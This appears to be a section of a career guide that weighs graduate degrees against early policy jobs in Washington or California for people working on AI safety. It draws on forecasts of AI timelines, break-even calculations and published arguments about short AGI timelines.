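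For many policy students, private loans are a poor substitute for federal ones. Krupnick (2026) reports in *Nowhere to turn* that their terms depend on the borrower's credit or on finding a co-signer, and that many lenders are wary of fields that may not lead to high earnings. Junior policy work fits that description. Private loans also don't qualify for Public Service Loan Forgiveness, which cancels the remaining debt on federal loans after ten years of payments while the borrower works in government or for an eligible non-profit.

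Higher pay takes a long time to cover the cost of the degree. Congressional staff with a master's earn about $15,000 a year more than colleagues with only undergraduate degrees, according to a survey that the guide cites. Even if the degree caused the whole difference, the extra pay before tax would take about 15 years to add up to $229,000. Most people considering this path care more about influence than pay, but they should still be able to name the jobs that the degree would help them get.

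Few students should assume they will pay full price. According to Georgetown University's *Tuition & Aid*, more than half of the graduate students at its School of Foreign Service receive money from the university. Princeton's policy school covers tuition for everyone it admits. Some agencies pay for part or all of an employee's master's degree, which is another reason to get the job first.

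## How AI timelines change the choice

A degree takes time as well as money, and people disagree about how much AI timelines should count against getting one. In early 2023, an adviser at 80,000 Hours argued that timelines should have little effect on whether someone does a PhD. By November 2026, some writers thought the decisive period might end within a year, and doubted that working on federal policy was the best use of that time.

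### The case for putting fit first

Lawsen (2023) argued in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* that how well a particular PhD suits someone usually matters much more than when AGI arrives. For example, some supervisors give far more support than others, and only some careers require the degree.

Lawsen illustrated the effect of timelines with forecasts from Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions. The median forecast for AGI was July 2027, but users gave a 41% chance that it would come after January 2029, which was then six years away. They also gave a 9% chance that AI had already met the site's criteria. Excluding that 9% leaves a 41 ÷ 91 = 45% chance that someone who delayed their career by six years would still be in time. The delay would need to make them about 2.2 times as effective to be worthwhile. Lawsen didn't trust the forecasts much, and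 so favored spreading the probabilities more widely and not planning around a single date.

The calculation treats work after AGI as worthless and assumes that a year of work before AGI is worth the same whenever it happens. A commenter objected that early work is worth more. The commenter expected the AI safety field to be growing by at least 10–20% a year when serious danger arrived, and estimated that a year of labour now could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one a decade later. Growth of 10–20% a year multiplies the field's size by 2.6 to 6.2 over ten years, so a tenfold difference would require faster growth. Some research must also wait for earlier results, so 100 people working for one year achieve much less than ten people working for ten years.

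The commenter added that people can have more impact if timelines are short. A community that gave equal odds to short, medium and long timelines might therefore put about 70% of its effort into short ones and 15% into each of the others. This still leaves room for some people to do PhDs, and fit seems a sensible way for each person to decide whether to do one.

Lawsen replied that a PhD replaces the most junior years of a career rather than delaying the whole career. PhD students also produce research, and people working shortly before AGI will have a better idea of what it will look like. If timelines shorten, leaving a PhD is easier than starting one, though this doesn't help a student who changes their mind only because AGI has arrived.

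These replies are stronger for research careers than for Washington ones. A policy master's student produces little that officials can use, and most policy jobs don't require a PhD. Lawsen accepted that it looks like a mistake to do a PhD before checking whether one can go straight into a job. People who want to work in Congress can check this with little effort by applying.

### Advice for people who expect AGI soon

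In November 2025, 80,000 Hours advised people to focus on AI earlier, while still building career capital, if they expect the key decisions to come within three to five years. It suggested shorter degrees, policy fellowships and jobs in Congress.

80,000 Hours still thought some career capital was often worth building, except for people highly confident in very short timelines, such as those who thought AGI fairly likely by 2027. It noted that the field was small, demand for capable people was growing rapidly and new institutions kept appearing. The exception for short timelines covered few people when 80,000 Hours wrote it, but it covers more now because several well-known forecasters have since come to expect AGI around 2027.

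Benjamin Todd described three scenarios for AI progress in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. In the fastest, AI can do AI research by itself within a couple of years, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the middle one, shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay AI that can do this research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop improving fairly soon and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

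Todd considered an argument for acting as if the fastest scenario were true. The world would be least prepared for it, so each person's work would matter more, and anyone who guessed wrong could usually find something else to do. But a student who has just started college might not graduate before AGI arrives. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, which could justify betting on a later date.

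Todd's compromise was to plan for a date somewhat later than the fastest scenario. Over time, a person becomes more able to help, but a given amount of work on AI makes less difference, and the date he chose is where these two trends cross. Established people have less career capital left to gain, so they can focus on the fastest scenario.

Impact is roughly ability multiplied by leverage, so another year of preparation is worthwhile if it raises that product. This test is more precise than the idea of two curves crossing. Suppose leverage falls by 20% a year. A student whose ability grows by 40% would multiply their impact by 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12 by preparing for another year. If their ability grew by only 20%, the multiplier would be 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and they would do better to stop preparing. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The person in Todd's example who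 gained influence over ten years was working in government, so the example supports patience more than it supports graduate school.

An EA Forum post from about August 2026 argues for much more urgency. Its author thinks the next one to four years may be critical, so a six-year PhD before doing anything useful "seems insane", though it would be perfectly defensible in ordinary times. They expect most of a person's impact to come in a few unpredictable policy windows, and advise people to get close to where these open and stay flexible enough to act.

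The author has seen many people go from knowing very little to being a top expert in some niche of AI policy within 12 months. This is plausible because some of the questions are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, but the author doesn't say how many people tried this and failed. The author also put the chance of fully automated AI research within one year at only about 10%, so the case against a long PhD depends mostly on what happens in the three years after that. The case against a two-year master's is much weaker, especially if it's part-time.

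### Calculating a break-even probability

In an EA Forum post in March 2026, a first-year university student described a simple way to compare such paths. The student's example is about technical AI safety research, not jobs in Washington. The student gave impact scores to starting research immediately and to staying in school to build foundations, under both short and medium timelines.

| Path | Impact if timelines are short | Impact if timelines are medium |
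|---|---|---|
| Technical research now | 5 | 2 |
| Staying in school | 0 | 50 |

If short and medium timelines are equally likely, research now has an expected impact of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5. Staying in school has 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25, about seven times as much.

The break-even probability is the probability of short timelines at which the two paths have equal expected impact. If *p* is that probability, then 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 0*p* + 50(1 − *p*). Rearranging gives:

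*p* = (50 − 2) ÷ ((5 − 0) + (50 − 2)) = 48 ÷ 53, or about 91%.

The break-even probability of short timelines is the gain from school under medium timelines, divided by the sum of that gain and the gain from doing research now under short timelines. On these numbers, leaving school would make sense only for someone more than 91% sure of short timelines.

The score of 2 reflects the student's assumption that someone who rushed into research would use up their savings without building deep foundations. But a junior job in Washington pays a salary and builds contacts and knowledge that the person can use later. Raising that score, while leaving the other three alone, changes the result a lot.

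| Impact of starting now if timelines are medium | Calculation | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 ÷ (5 + 48) | 91% |
| 30 | 20 ÷ (5 + 20) | 80% |
| 45 | 5 ÷ (5 + 5) | 50% |

At a score of 50 or more, starting now would be better however likely short timelines are. So the choice depends mainly on how much more useful someone would be after a degree than after spending the same years in Washington. The difference could be large for a future DARPA programme manager, who may well need a PhD, and close to zero for someone who wants to stay in Congress.

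The break-even also depends on the junior staffer's score of 5 under short timelines. If that score were only 1, and the score under medium timelines were 45, the break-even would be 5 ÷ (1 + 5), or 83%. A person who thinks junior staff have almost no influence should therefore be slower to give up a degree, even if they expect AGI soon.

All these scores are invented, so the percentages are not evidence about anyone's career. The calculation also treats the choice as permanent, but a staffer who sees in 2029 that AI progress has stalled can still get a master's. That is a reason to score starting now higher under medium timelines.

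### What someone deciding in December 2026 could expect

The table gives dates for each path, assuming that a job hunter finds a position in Congress in 2027 and that both degrees start that autumn. It uses 80,000 Hours' optimistic estimate that going from intern to an influential role takes two to three years.

| Path | Key dates | AI automates AI research by about 2028 | AI automates AI research in the early 2030s | Progress stalls for decades |
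|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job in Congress | Start in 2027, influential role in 2029–2030 | Still junior | Perhaps already influential | Time for a full career and a later degree |
| Two-year master's | Graduate in mid-2029 | Still studying | A few years into a policy job | Time for a full career |
| Six-year PhD | Graduate in mid-2033 | Still studying | Still studying or newly graduated | Time for a full career |

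Under the fastest scenario, nobody who starts now is likely to be senior in time. A staffer could still brief a member of Congress during a crisis, while a student would be in class. The value of that access depends on whether the office listens to its junior staff. Very short timelines also leave a new staffer little time to become useful, so they are a weaker argument for a job in Congress than they first appear.

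The timing argument for starting work first is strongest in the middle scenario. By 2031 the staffer could have four years' experience and the master's graduate about two, though the graduate might have entered at a higher level, which would narrow the gap. The PhD student might miss the main decisions unless officials were already using the student's research.

If progress stalls for decades, a difference of two years at the start of a career hardly matters, and people can choose mainly by fit and cost. Someone who starts work in Washington in 2027 and begins a three-year part-time master's that autumn would finish in 2030 without having left the city. This path works fairly well in all three scenarios for anyone who can find a job with manageable hours.

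### How much forecasts move

Timeline forecasts have recently changed in less time than it takes to finish a degree. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The update defines an automated coder as AI so good at software engineering that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

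Members of the same group, the AI Futures Project, made a larger change that November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of any of them, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

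Their biggest reason was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. This is important evidence, but it comes from one company, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

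Forecasts can also lengthen. Around the end of 2024, Nikola Jurkovic, who has run workshops on planning for short timelines, had a median forecast of 2027 for AGI. Jurkovic later moved to a longer forecast, then in November 2026 returned to about the end of 2027, mainly because of the METR report.

Todd's May scenarios may also need adjusting. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone, including Todd, had underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and it would have been fairly accurate to assume that advances they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months. This is a reason to give the fastest scenario more weight than it might have seemed to deserve in May, though forecasters who have just corrected for underestimating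 progress could now overestimate it.

Even the shorter forecasts don't justify ignoring later dates. If someone takes the AI Futures Project's 35–65% as their probability of short timelines, the whole range is well below the student's 91% break-even, though it extends above and below 50%. Those forecasts are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. If governments or companies did slow it, people would have more time to use their career capital, and the officials managing the slowdown would need staff who understood it.

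A plan should therefore still make sense when forecasts change again. Before committing to a full-time degree, applicants could ask themselves what they would do if their timelines halved during the first year. A student who could move into a policy job at that point is taking a smaller risk than one whose plan depends on graduating.

### Whether Washington is still the right place

The most radical recent argument concerns where to work as well as whether to build credentials first. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) estimates that the median date for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. Jurkovic concludes that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months, and that most non-technical people in AI safety are doing work that will come too late to help.

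Jurkovic wants them to try to persuade AI companies to slow down without government involvement, or to lobby California for a law or executive order. Lobbying Congress or the Trump administration becomes one of the best options only if a major AI incident happens within about six months. On this view, a newcomer who spends 2027 answering phones on Capitol Hill is in the wrong place and on too slow a path.

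California has some clear attractions. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, cites Jurkovic's estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time people work on AI safety legislation there, so one more would add about 7%. In November, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom called for state powers to order emergency shutdowns and to limit AI systems' ability to train more powerful successors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, consider the states the most promising route to fast action, and report that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

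The timetable is still very tight. Moses explains that California bills usually take effect the following January. To act within 6 to 12 months, supporters would need an urgent bill passed by a two-thirds vote, a budget provision, an executive order or emergency powers. The federal Justice Department also has a task force that challenges state AI laws.

Companies might respond to a strict law by moving their headquarters or staff out of California. Jurkovic replies that moving would be extremely costly and would slow them down. This is reasonable for the first months after a move, when companies would be losing or relocating researchers, but less convincing over several years.

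There is also a good case that Washington still matters on short timelines. Hashim and colleagues think the prospects for a federal law within a few months are grim, but far from hopeless. They point to new bills in the House and growing calls from members of Congress to ban AI systems from building their successors. They also quote the journalist Kelsey Piper, who calls relying on companies to slow themselves down "a terrible plan" and thinks people underestimate how quickly Congress can act.

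The details of a modest bill could matter too. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that Congress might pass a bipartisan AI safety bill in its next session and that the wording is still open. People involved in drafting told the author about possible rules for independent organisations that would check AI companies' safety. One version would admit only for-profit organisations, and another would bar any that took money from funders linked to the companies. Such rules could exclude METR and other experienced evaluators. This is second-hand information about unfinished drafts, but a well-informed staffer could notice this sort of problem.

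Jurkovic's advice suits people who already have contacts or a reputation better than it suits most new graduates. A company executive has little reason to listen to a stranger with no record in AI, and an inexperienced lobbyist working to a six-month deadline could easily promote a badly drafted bill. A new graduate could instead do research or organising for an established campaign, where someone more experienced would check the work.

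Working in state government is another way to act on this argument. 80,000 Hours says state jobs are generally less competitive than federal ones and often give people more responsibility earlier. State offices also tend to have less technical expertise, so one capable recruit can make a large difference. The skills transfer to Washington, though many of the contacts won't. For someone who already lives in California, a legislative job in Sacramento could be a better first move than an internship in Congress, even if AGI is ten years away.
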